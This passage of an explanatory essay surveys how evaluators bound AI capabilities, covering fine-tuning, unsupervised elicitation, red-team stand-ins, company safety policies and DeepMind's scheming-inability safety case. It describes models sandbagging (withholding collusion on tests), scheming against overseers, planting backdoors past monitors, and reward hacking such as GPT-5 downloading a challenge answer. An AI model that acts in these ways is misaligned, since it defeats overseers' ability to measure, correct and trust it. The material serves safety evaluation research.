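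Finally, training may be unable to bring out some abilities. Suppose a model carries a memory forward as it works, and its developers trained it to learn from experience over a few days. It might also learn well over a month, even though nobody trained it to. Training it directly on month-long tasks may not work, because the usual methods have problems with very long sequences. If the model then failed to show its long-term learning in a test, the evaluator would have no training procedure to bring it out. This example is speculative, but it shows how a model's maximum could exceed anything fine-tuning reveals.

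Clymer also questions whether a random split protects the evaluator as well as Hubinger implies. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, such as colluding with other models and avoiding monitoring, and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. Collusion is in the test set, and the trained model does badly on it. The developer wants to conclude that the model can't collude.

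But the model may be holding back on collusion alone, which would make sense if collusion mattered most to its plans. It would then have done its best on all five training tasks, leaving no underperformance for training to correct, and it would still have held back on collusion in the test. A single withheld task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set. If the model held back on two tasks, both would land there 22% of the time, and if it held back on three, all three would land there 8% of the time. The split is therefore fairly good at catching a model that underperforms on many tasks, but not one that withholds a single ability.

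More tasks would help if several involved collusion, because a random split would almost certainly put some of those in the training set. With only ten tasks, Clymer advises developers to ask directly whether the model would plausibly hold back on the training tasks too, rather than rely on the random split.

Clymer credits Fabien Roger with pointing out a further problem with long answers. In supervised training, the model predicts each word of an answer that a human wrote, but during the test it continues an answer it is writing itself. A model that can recognise its own writing could tell training from testing, so the two are never quite the same for long tasks. Evaluators can reduce the difference by mixing human and model text irregularly within the demonstrations. Hubinger mostly trusts supervised tests, but Clymer calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

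### When nobody has the right answers

If human examples and marks are the weak point, an evaluator could try to do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method called internal coherence maximisation. It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict text, and a set of unlabelled statements. The method searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. The hope is that the labels that fit together best are the true ones.

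An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without any human labels scored about as well on average as a version trained with the human labels Anthropic uses in production. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and code.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, gives reasons to be less impressed. It reports that much cruder methods nearly matched training on correct labels for some standard datasets. On one of them, Alpaca, showing the model a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of showing it correctly labelled examples. A random label can't teach the model which answers are right, so the example presumably helped by showing what kind of answer to give.

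These results came from small training sets. With the full sets, which are over ten times larger, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about a further 10 points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing internal coherence maximisation. On Alpaca, its labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the run finished. They see no strong reason to expect the simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from a powerful model, because a mistake that most humans share can be just as consistent as the truth.

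*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this worry on two versions of Llama 3.1, an older open model from Meta. The researchers built datasets with three difficulties that real work would probably involve.

- **Something more eye-catching than the truth.** The model had to choose between two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, picked at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by over 10 percentage points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.
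- **Lopsided examples.** The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after seeing examples that were at least 99% safe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only one method got above 0.75. It had trained on an easy task with known answers, namely comparing the sizes of numbers, and it scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one.
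- **Questions with no definite answer.** The methods were about as confident about contested political claims as they were about school maths.

No technique did reliably well on any of the three, and combining techniques helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures may go unnoticed, since people will use these methods where they have no answers to compare with. Their experiments used prompts and simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They didn't fine-tune models on self-generated labels, as internal coherence maximisation does, or study models that try to interfere. The results are therefore a reason for caution about the general approach rather than a direct test of that method.

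*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a different method, peer prediction, which economists developed for surveys in which nobody can verify the answers. Roughly, it scores an answer by how well it helps to predict what others say, with the scoring rule designed so that honest answers score highest. The paper applies the method to language models, claims that it resists deception, and reports that training with it made deceptive models more accurate. Such a guarantee establishes which answers the scoring rewards, but a given model may not respond to the reward as the theory assumes.

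Even a perfect label-free method could show only which answers a model takes to be true. An upper bound on hacking ability concerns the best performance the model could give over a long task, which no set of true-or-false labels can measure.

### Recovering an ability and teaching one

Fine-tuning can also teach new skills, so a model's score after training may overstate what it could do before. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can behave well in tests and then misbehave when the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Clymer suspects that even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could learn to do this from examples. If the developer trains the model on this behavior and then tests for it, success shows little about whether the model could do it before training. The developer can reduce this problem by making the training tasks less like the test tasks, but then the model might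 hold back only on the test tasks, as in the case of collusion.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the difference between recovering an ability and teaching one. The idea is that recovering an ability should take very little information from the training examples, while teaching one should take a lot.

If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 0 bits if the model was certain of the answer, 1 bit if it gave the answer a 50% chance, and 3 bits if it gave it one chance in eight. As the model trains on n examples, we record its loss on each one just *before* it learns from that example. The sum of these losses is the description length, or MDL, which is the number of bits you would need to send the answers to someone who had an identical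 copy of the model and trained it in step with yours.

Some of that surprise may remain after training, because the task is noisy or the model never fully learns it. Let L be the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The excess description length is

EDL = MDL − n × L.

The EDL estimates how much information the model took from the training examples and can use on new ones. If the labels are random, nothing in them carries over to new examples, so it is about zero no matter how long the training lasts.

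Recovery can take very few bits. Say a model can already translate English into eight languages, and a task requires one of them but doesn't say which. Assume each sentence has one correct translation per language. The model gives each language a probability of one in eight, so encoding the first example, in Welsh, takes 3 bits. After that the model always answers in Welsh and makes no errors, so L is 0 and the EDL is 3 bits. One example has raised its success rate from 12.5% to 100%. After nine more examples, the EDL is still 3 bits, or 0.3 bits per example.

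Teaching looks different. In another of the toy models from Donoway and colleagues, the task requires K separate pieces of knowledge, and each example covers one of them at random. An unfamiliar piece costs Δ bits more than a familiar one. After n examples, with u = n/K, the expected EDL is approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)].

Take 100 facts, each costing 10 bits until the model has seen it and nothing afterwards.

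| Training examples | Share of the facts learned | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 39% | 90 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 264 | 2.6 |
| 179 | 83% | 534 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 99% | 960 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The total approaches 1,000 bits, over three hundred times the total in the translation case. The information gained per example, shown in the last column, rises for a while when training teaches an ability, because the model at first knows too few facts to do well on new questions. When training recovers an ability, the gain per example falls from the start, because the first example or two supply nearly all the information.

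The toy models are much simpler than real training, but Donoway and colleagues say that experiments in a companion paper show the same two patterns in several small open models. In one case, teaching a model multiplication beforehand meant that training on a later task recovered an existing ability instead of teaching a new one, and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often bring out much of a model's maximum performance when the model already has the ability. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning would.

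This matters for misuse because people with little data or computing power can recover an ability that takes three bits of information to recover. An ability that takes a lot of teaching is harder for them to get, although they may be able to buy or steal the data.

EDL is a limited test of what the original model could do. It depends on the training algorithm, so a poor training run can give a different figure from a good one. The theory covers only supervised training, and EDL measures how much a model's predictions improved without showing how. A model that resists training might also improve slowly at first, producing a curve like that of a model being taught something new. The evaluator would then wrongly think that the original model lacked the ability.

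An evaluator might train the fact-learning model on 500 examples, get a score of 99%, and report this as the maximum for the model the developer plans to release. That model knew none of the facts before this training, so the figure is far too high for customers who can only write prompts, unless they already have the facts and paste them in. The score is a valid lower bound only for someone who can train the model in the same way.

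An estimate that is too high in this way still works as an upper bound, though it may lead a developer to restrict a model that was safe to release. A failure after training is more informative. If a model still fails at a task after thorough training on good examples, either it couldn't learn the task from them or one of the problems that Hubinger and Clymer describe interfered. Such a failure is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure under prompts alone, because the training could have supplied whatever the model lacked.

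## The view that a maximum can be argued for stated users and conditions

A model's failure after thorough training is evidence about what it could do for someone who can train it. Most users can't train a model, and an official deciding about a release usually cares about certain people using the model in certain ways. Joshua Clymer's essay for Redwood Research includes that restriction in its definition of a capability evaluation, which produces a number that a model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a given deployment. Clymer therefore doesn't need a limit on everything the model could ever do, which Barnett and Thiergart think present methods can't provide.

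### Four steps from a risk to a bound

The developer first chooses a measure of risk, which can be a yes-or-no outcome or a quantity, such as the number of back doors a model inserts into the company's code each month. The developer then builds a proxy task that resembles the real one or contains its easier parts, and tries to elicit the best performance the model could give on it. Finally, the developer extrapolates from the proxy to the original measure.

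Clymer illustrates the steps with the study *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*. The researchers worried that a model working as a programmer might plant back doors in the code, so their measure of risk was proportional to the number it planted over a whole deployment. As a proxy, they used programming problems in which the model tried to plant back doors while monitors looked for them. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, prompted the model to carry out promising attacks. The researchers then used statistics and game theory to make a deliberately pessimistic estimate for an actual deployment.

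The same test result may be reassuring for one company and alarming for another, depending on how many tasks each gives the model. Suppose tests show that a model gets a back door past the monitors in at most 0.1% of tasks. A company that gives the model 20,000 tasks a month should expect up to 20 back doors a month, while one that gives it 200 should expect at most one every five months on average.

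### Stand-ins for the users

A deployed model can turn out more dangerous than its tests suggested because people may find a way to get something dangerous out of it, or because it may meet inputs that trigger behavior it never showed in testing. Clymer calls the corresponding kinds of elicitation human-bounding and generalization-bounding. In both, the evaluator replaces an untrusted person or model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous.

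Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for one group of users, terrorists who work alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous performance from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. The argument requires the best score from the procedures the team tried to be at least as high as the best score from any procedure the terrorists could run. The team doesn't have to try all of the terrorists' procedures, as long as it finds something that works as well as the best of them.

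Clymer treats this as a comparison of labor and skills, and labor depends on time as well as headcount. If 50 attackers each spent 1,000 hours on the model over a year, 100 contractors working 40-hour weeks would need twelve and a half weeks to match their 50,000 hours. Contractors can also share what they find, which people working alone can't do. But only one attacker has to succeed, so the team has to match the best attacker rather than the average. Until someone tests a red team against real users, the claim that it matches them is an informed guess.

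The argument fails if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone, including people far more skilled than the contractors, can then modify the model and publish the improvements for others to use. Clymer doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.

Methods also improve over time. Lone terrorists can use whatever researchers publish, but a red team can use it too, and can keep up with them as long as it continues testing. If the weights are secure on the developer's servers, the developer can rerun the tests, notice if users can do more harm with the model, and respond. A developer that has published the weights can also notice this, but can't recall the copies.

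Clymer therefore claims a bound only for a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Real deployments change, so the developer treats each one as a series of short stationary periods and tests again as harnesses and training methods improve. Each result is valid only for a limited time. Suppose a red team scores 30% on a proxy task, 50% would be dangerous, and new methods add three percentage points a month. The score would reach 50% in a little under seven months. If the developer tests every four months, new methods could add 12 points between tests, leaving eight points of the original 20-point margin to cover anything the red team missed.

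### Stand-ins for the model

Human users aren't the only unknown. To find out how an untrusted model might behave after release, an evaluator can build a version that behaves as badly as the original plausibly could. A helpful-only version may be enough, and Clymer sets out how a developer would argue for this:

1. The developer lists the ways in which the model might do worse in the test than in use.
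2. Helpful-only training would remove most of them.
3. The ones that remain are unlikely.

The list might include sandbagging, a reluctance to do harm that remains after the training, and a habit of imitating people, which would hold the model back on tasks that people do badly. The second step depends on how many tasks each problem affects. Reluctance to do harm should appear on many harmful tasks, so a developer who trains the model on a few of them will probably remove it from the rest. Sandbagging may be confined to a single task, as in the collusion example, and ordinary helpful-only training might then never remove it.

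The developer can then either train the model on the dangerous tasks themselves, which has the difficulties that Hubinger and Clymer describe, or argue that the model isn't sandbagging, perhaps because it can't work out how. In 2025 Clymer thought that the models of the time weren't capable of such targeted sandbagging. That would support a bound for those models, but developers can't keep reusing the argument as models improve.

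### A protocol for trying hard enough

A red team that does its job badly is a poor stand-in. METR's 2024 guidelines were an early attempt to specify how much elicitation is enough. They aim for a score that represents what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without requiring the evaluator to make all those enhancements.

The evaluator uses one set of tasks to improve the agent, the development set, and another for the final score, the test set. The evaluator first fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, gives it a command line, lets it reason in writing, and helps it manage long tasks. The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three types.

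| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fixes the problem and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leaves the failure in the score, after trying to fix such problems on the development set |
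| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fixes it like a spurious failure, or works on it beforehand and lets any remaining failures count |

Counting a refusal as a success makes sense for an upper bound. Someone who stole the model could train the refusal away, and the evaluator doesn't know whether the model would then finish the task, so the safe assumption is that it would. The resulting score is no longer a lower bound, because it counts tasks the model never completed.

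METR also says the evaluator can stop only after dealing with every spurious failure on the development set and then addressing all the major types of failure, or the five most important if new types keep appearing. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8, suggest a problem with the task or the elicitation. If the score falls after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

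At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is wide enough. METR suggests checking these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing forecasts with what agents eventually achieve. Unlike the ecologist, evaluators don't yet know how often their searches miss an ability, but they would begin to learn this with enough such checks.

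METR said that it hadn't yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types of failure are distinct. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the nearest recent equivalent for tests that software marks. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. For tests of agents, the document refers evaluators to several others, including METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*.

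The network recommends dividing the questions into three sets instead of two. The evaluator uses two to five questions to become familiar with the model, 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Without a separate final set, the evaluator may pick a prompt that happens to suit the questions it was tuned on. This division leaves fewer questions for the final test. With 100 questions, the last set might contain only 20, and if a model failed all of them, it might still be able to answer up to 14% of such questions, according to the formula for repeated failures. The network adds that evaluators with a very large set don't need to use as large a share for tuning.

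The document's definition of elicitation doesn't always involve looking for a maximum. An evaluator may want to bring out only as much ability as is relevant to the question. Interpreting results is also outside the document's scope, so it includes no rule for deciding when a failure is good enough evidence of a maximum.

### A forecast with an upper limit

The researcher Marius Hobbhahn made the forecasting proposal described earlier. Like Clymer, he specifies whose effort he means, such as a well-motivated group willing to spend a million dollars improving a model four years from now. Clymer wants a red team to match the attackers, but Hobbhahn would extrapolate from the effort evaluators have already made. He expects researchers to find regular trends in how agents improve with scale and to get a decent sense of how fast elicitation methods are advancing.

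In a hypothetical example, a model succeeds at 10% of the tasks when evaluators spend $1,000 on elicitation, 20% when they spend $10,000, and 30% when they spend $100,000. If the trend continues, it would succeed at 40% with $1 million. The developer has decided to treat any model that could reach 50% as dangerous.

The central forecast of 40% is below that level, but the decision depends on the forecast's upper limit. If the errors in past forecasts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% upper limit would be 40 + 1.64 × 10, or about 56%, and the developer would have to treat the model as dangerous. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit would be about 48%, and the developer could treat it as safe. The decisions differ only because of the accuracy of past forecasts, since the test results are the same in both cases.

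This is a better justification for the safety margin than "we left some room". It still assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, and the jump on CyberSecEval 2 is a reason to doubt that.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to request information, access models and recall them take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

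As well as matching elicitation to likely misusers, signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. They can do this by adjusting the computing budget, harness, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. The code's glossary describes the goal of elicitation as measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", so companies need a well-supported estimate rather than certainty.

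The code also makes it harder to pass by testing a restrained version of a model. For risk assessment, "model" generally covers the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards. The code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and underperforming.

METR (2025) wrote an example framework to show how a company might follow the code. The framework requires "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify how wide they should be. If it uses "appropriate" as the code's glossary defines it, the word means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which leaves the company to choose the width.

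Elsewhere the code is much more specific about an adversary. It defines a non-state external threat as an operation by a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million. The group already has major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. This definition concerns attacks on an organisation, not people seeking a model's help, but it shows how precisely regulators could describe the users a bound should cover. Ten such people would work about 10,400 hours over six months. Clymer's 100 contractors could match those hours in under three weeks, but they would also need the same skills.

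METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds provisions on elicitation in the policies of seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The three best-known developers have handled the problem of maximums differently.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 let the company deploy a model under its lighter safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. The current version (2026), in effect from July 2026, depends more on written argument. It recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophes significantly more likely. Anthropic admits it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors don't.

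The policy nevertheless describes users quite precisely. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns a well-resourced team trying to develop new ones, perhaps with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. The argument for safety has to cover both people who use Anthropic's products and people who steal the weights.

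Anthropic also plans to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which is similar to the repeated assessment Clymer recommends. It wants its internal red team to become better at getting past its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programs combined, which pay people who report flaws. That goal concerns safeguards, but checking whether the team meets it would directly compare a stand-in team with a real group of outsiders.

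OpenAI's policy is closer to Barnett and Thiergart's view. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI regards "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging among the areas that could pose severe risks but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company determines whether a risk is acceptable, and has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

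Google DeepMind (2025) also leaves a safety margin by using early-warning evaluations and applying safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added lower "tracked" levels in some domains. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk welcomes these levels but criticises the company for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

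### Deciding without a bound

Companies have to make decisions even when the evidence is unclear. Let L be the highest capability that evaluators have demonstrated, U the highest they consider plausible, and T the threshold for dangerous capability. If L is at or above T, the model has crossed the threshold. If U is below T, evaluators can rule that out. The decision is hard when L < T ≤ U, because evaluators haven't demonstrated the dangerous capability but can't rule it out.

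In 2025 OpenAI placed its o3 and o4-mini models in the second group. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. This determination is consistent with treating each elicitation as a lower bound only if OpenAI had other grounds for believing the true maximum was below High, such as a wide gap between the scores and the threshold.

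That gap became harder to defend as models improved. In June 2025, with its models approaching High in biology, OpenAI described plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing and tighter security. In February 2026, it treated GPT‑5.3‑Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. In August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level above High, in its forthcoming Astra model.

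OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

Under a precautionary rating, a developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold treats it as if it had. The developer doesn't have to wait for a demonstration of the dangerous ability, and it can't use its uncertainty as a reason to release the model with lighter safeguards. However, some harmless models will face unnecessary restrictions.

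A precautionary policy still needs an upper bound. A developer who thought that no test could ever limit U would have to treat every model as Critical, including very weak ones, while one who set U just above the latest score would hardly ever use the rule. The policy works well only if the developer has a reasonable way of setting U, which takes the same judgments about users, effort and time that Clymer and Hobbhahn try to make explicit.

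In September 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 meets CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new ones. Meeting CB-1 leads to stronger safeguards, so a mistake in that judgment would mostly waste money and cause inconvenience. A mistake about CB-2 could leave safeguards too weak, and the judgment that the model doesn't meet it is a claim about the most a well-resourced team could do with the model.

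Anthropic's definition of CB-2 requires a model to be able to replace expertise that perhaps only hundreds of world-leading specialists have, from design through to deployment. A model could help an expert team a good deal and still fall short, so the finding that Opus 5.5 hasn't reached CB-2 doesn't show that it is useless to such a team. To support even that narrower finding by Clymer's method, evaluators would need a stand-in team as capable as the one in the definition, and a safe proxy for work that very few people can do or judge.

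### DeepMind's case that its model cannot scheme

Google DeepMind has published one of the most complete inability arguments. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Stealth here is the ability to act without overseers noticing. The argument has this form:

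1. To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if the two premises are true. DeepMind supports the first with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on proxy tasks. The argument is attractive because it would work whatever the model's goals were, and nobody knows how to prove that a model has good goals.

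The "or" in the second premise also seems to provide a backup. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If the two were independent, the chance that it had both would be 1%, but they may not be. If there is a 5% chance that the model has both abilities and is concealing them, the chance that it has both is at least 5%, no matter how many separate tests it failed.

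In April 2026 six outside reviewers published an assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Each had spent about a day a week on it for three months. They applied a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in which a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and every step has to be explicit. They found six faults in the way DeepMind had built its argument:

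- The main claim is incomplete. It doesn't specify the system, the deployment or the harm precisely enough to assess.
- The argument relies on an "or", so it doesn't commit to which of the two abilities the model lacks.
- Key terms lack adequate definitions. "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- Some steps lack a warrant, which is a statement of why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one.
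- Some defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt a step, remain unresolved. DeepMind lists several itself but doesn't estimate how much risk they leave.
- The case doesn't properly connect the evidence to the claims it is meant to support.

Several of these criticisms affect what the conclusion means. The main claim is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but the phrase in the paper's abstract is "almost certainly incapable", and much of the paper concerns only harm through scheming. It is also unclear whether the claim covers the model by itself or the model with tools, memory and guardrails. In the terms used earlier, DeepMind hasn't fully specified E.

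Barrett and colleagues also dispute the first premise. DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers respond with two accidents in which ordinary checks failed to stop a faulty change, which did its damage without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost at least an estimated $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million.

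The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the broad claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The Knight Capital case is weaker because its losses were below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they don't directly show how easily someone could do such damage on purpose. But they suggest that a saboteur who needed to get only one bad change past the checks might not need exceptional stealth.

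The reviewers were more favourable to DeepMind on the second premise. They asked whether each result was more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness. Most of the doubt is therefore about the step from the proxy tasks to real use, the last of Clymer's four steps.

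The reviewers doubt this because the awareness tests cover a narrow range and the stealth tests are less independent of one another than their number suggests. The model might also have tools or accumulated information in deployment that it lacked in the tests. DeepMind hasn't proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, although it is hard to see how any developer could with present methods. The reviewers think that tests of outward behavior can't by themselves give enough assurance for a decision with such high stakes, and they also want evidence about how the company develops and oversees its models.

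Human oversight is another weak point. DeepMind compares an AI with a human employee, but an AI can work faster, produce more than people can check, and repeat the same mistake across many copies. If the monitoring is poor, even a clumsy model might do serious damage. The reviewers also noted that an argument that relies this heavily on oversight is partly about control, meaning how well people can contain a model, and not only about what the model cannot do.

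DeepMind extends its case to immediate successors of the model within four months. Similarly, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below one, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the critical level. But the company is also working to improve its models' planning and their understanding of their situation, because customers want those abilities. The reviewers therefore ask for specific triggers, such as a model update or a jump in capability, that would require DeepMind to reassess the case before the four months end.

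DeepMind had a limited part in the review. Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, clarified the main claim before the work began, and the company could comment on a draft. The reviewers understood from this that DeepMind had deliberately made the claim broad because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This assumption explains the wording but makes the argument depend more on oversight, which the reviewers found poorly specified.

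The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They judged DeepMind's safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for such a decision or meant it as research. They praised the case as unusually explicit, and nothing in their review shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro can scheme effectively. A narrower claim would answer many of their objections if it specified which teams use the model, what tools it has, how its work is checked and when the claim expires. It would still be doubtful whether the proxy tasks predict real use, because narrowing the claim wouldn't make the tests more realistic.

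## When a pass or a fail can be taken at face value

Barnett and Thiergart, Hubinger, and Clymer disagree about whether evaluations can set an upper limit on what a model can do, but they all assume that a model that passes a test can do what the test asks. That is true only if the pass is valid, and during 2026 evaluators found large numbers of invalid passes, including some that counted toward the field's most widely quoted scores.

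A recorded pass gives a lower bound if five conditions hold:

1. The model did the task in the way the evaluator intended.
2. It didn't already know the answer and didn't look it up.
3. The scorer was right to accept the work.
4. Nobody gave the model help that the report leaves out.
5. The evaluator didn't pick the result from many attempts without saying so.

The last two are about disclosure. A model that solves a task in only 5% of attempts will probably succeed at least once in 40, and a report that shows only that success makes the model look reliable. If the report gives the number of attempts, the success is a lower bound on what the model can do for anyone who can make 40 attempts and tell which one worked. The same applies to human help. A hint that the flaw is in the login page may save the model most of the work, but if the report declares the hint, the pass is still a lower bound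 on what the model can do with someone who could give that hint.

The first condition refers to the evaluator's intention. NIST, the American standards agency, explained in November 2025 that a model can find an unintended solution without breaking any written rule, and perhaps without understanding that anyone would object. The score still doesn't measure what the evaluator wanted it to. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) divides the problem into solution contamination, where the model gets information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In one of CAISI's hacking tests, GPT-5 downloaded the answer from an online write-up of the challenge.

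A pass can be valid even if the task exposed the answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) disqualifies a pass only if the record shows that the task exposed the answer, that the model used it, and that this affected the score. For example, a pass still counts if the model never opened the file containing the answer.

A failure counts against the model only if the task was solvable, the scorer would have accepted correct work, the model tried instead of refusing or holding back, and its tools worked. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) took 158 recorded failures from five tests of agents that operate websites and desktop software, set a few aside for calibration, and sorted the rest into genuine agent failures, correct work that the scorer rejected, broken tasks, and cases with too little evidence to decide. Because the sample contained only failures, the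 study could not find incorrect work that the scorer had accepted, and neither can any other audit that starts from failures.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked evaluators to check every result for five hazards: reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken problems and sandbagging. It wants reports to say how many samples refusals spoiled, which successes the evaluators disqualified, and how much the result depends on disqualifying them. OpenAI treats broken problems mainly as a cause of low scores, but some of its examples, such as an answer file left in the test environment, would raise scores.

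| Fault | Example | Effect on the score | Bound it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model extracts the hidden tests and writes code to satisfy them | Up | Lower |
| Contamination | The answer is in the training data or on the web | Up | Lower |
| Lenient scoring | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Up | Lower |
| Undeclared help or selection | The report presents the best of 40 attempts as one attempt | Up | Lower |
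| Strict scoring | The tests require a function name that the instructions never mention | Down | Upper |
| Wrong answer key | The scorer marks a correct proof or number as wrong | Down | Upper |
| Unsolvable task | A file that the model needs is missing | Down | Upper |
| Refusal, sandbagging or technical fault | The model declines, holds back or loses its tools | Down | Upper |

### How METR's estimates depend on cheating

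METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, so it describes how hard the task is, and says nothing about how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then makes six independent runs at each task. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

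P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. A lower bound of 13 hours would therefore have been about twice what the model had shown.

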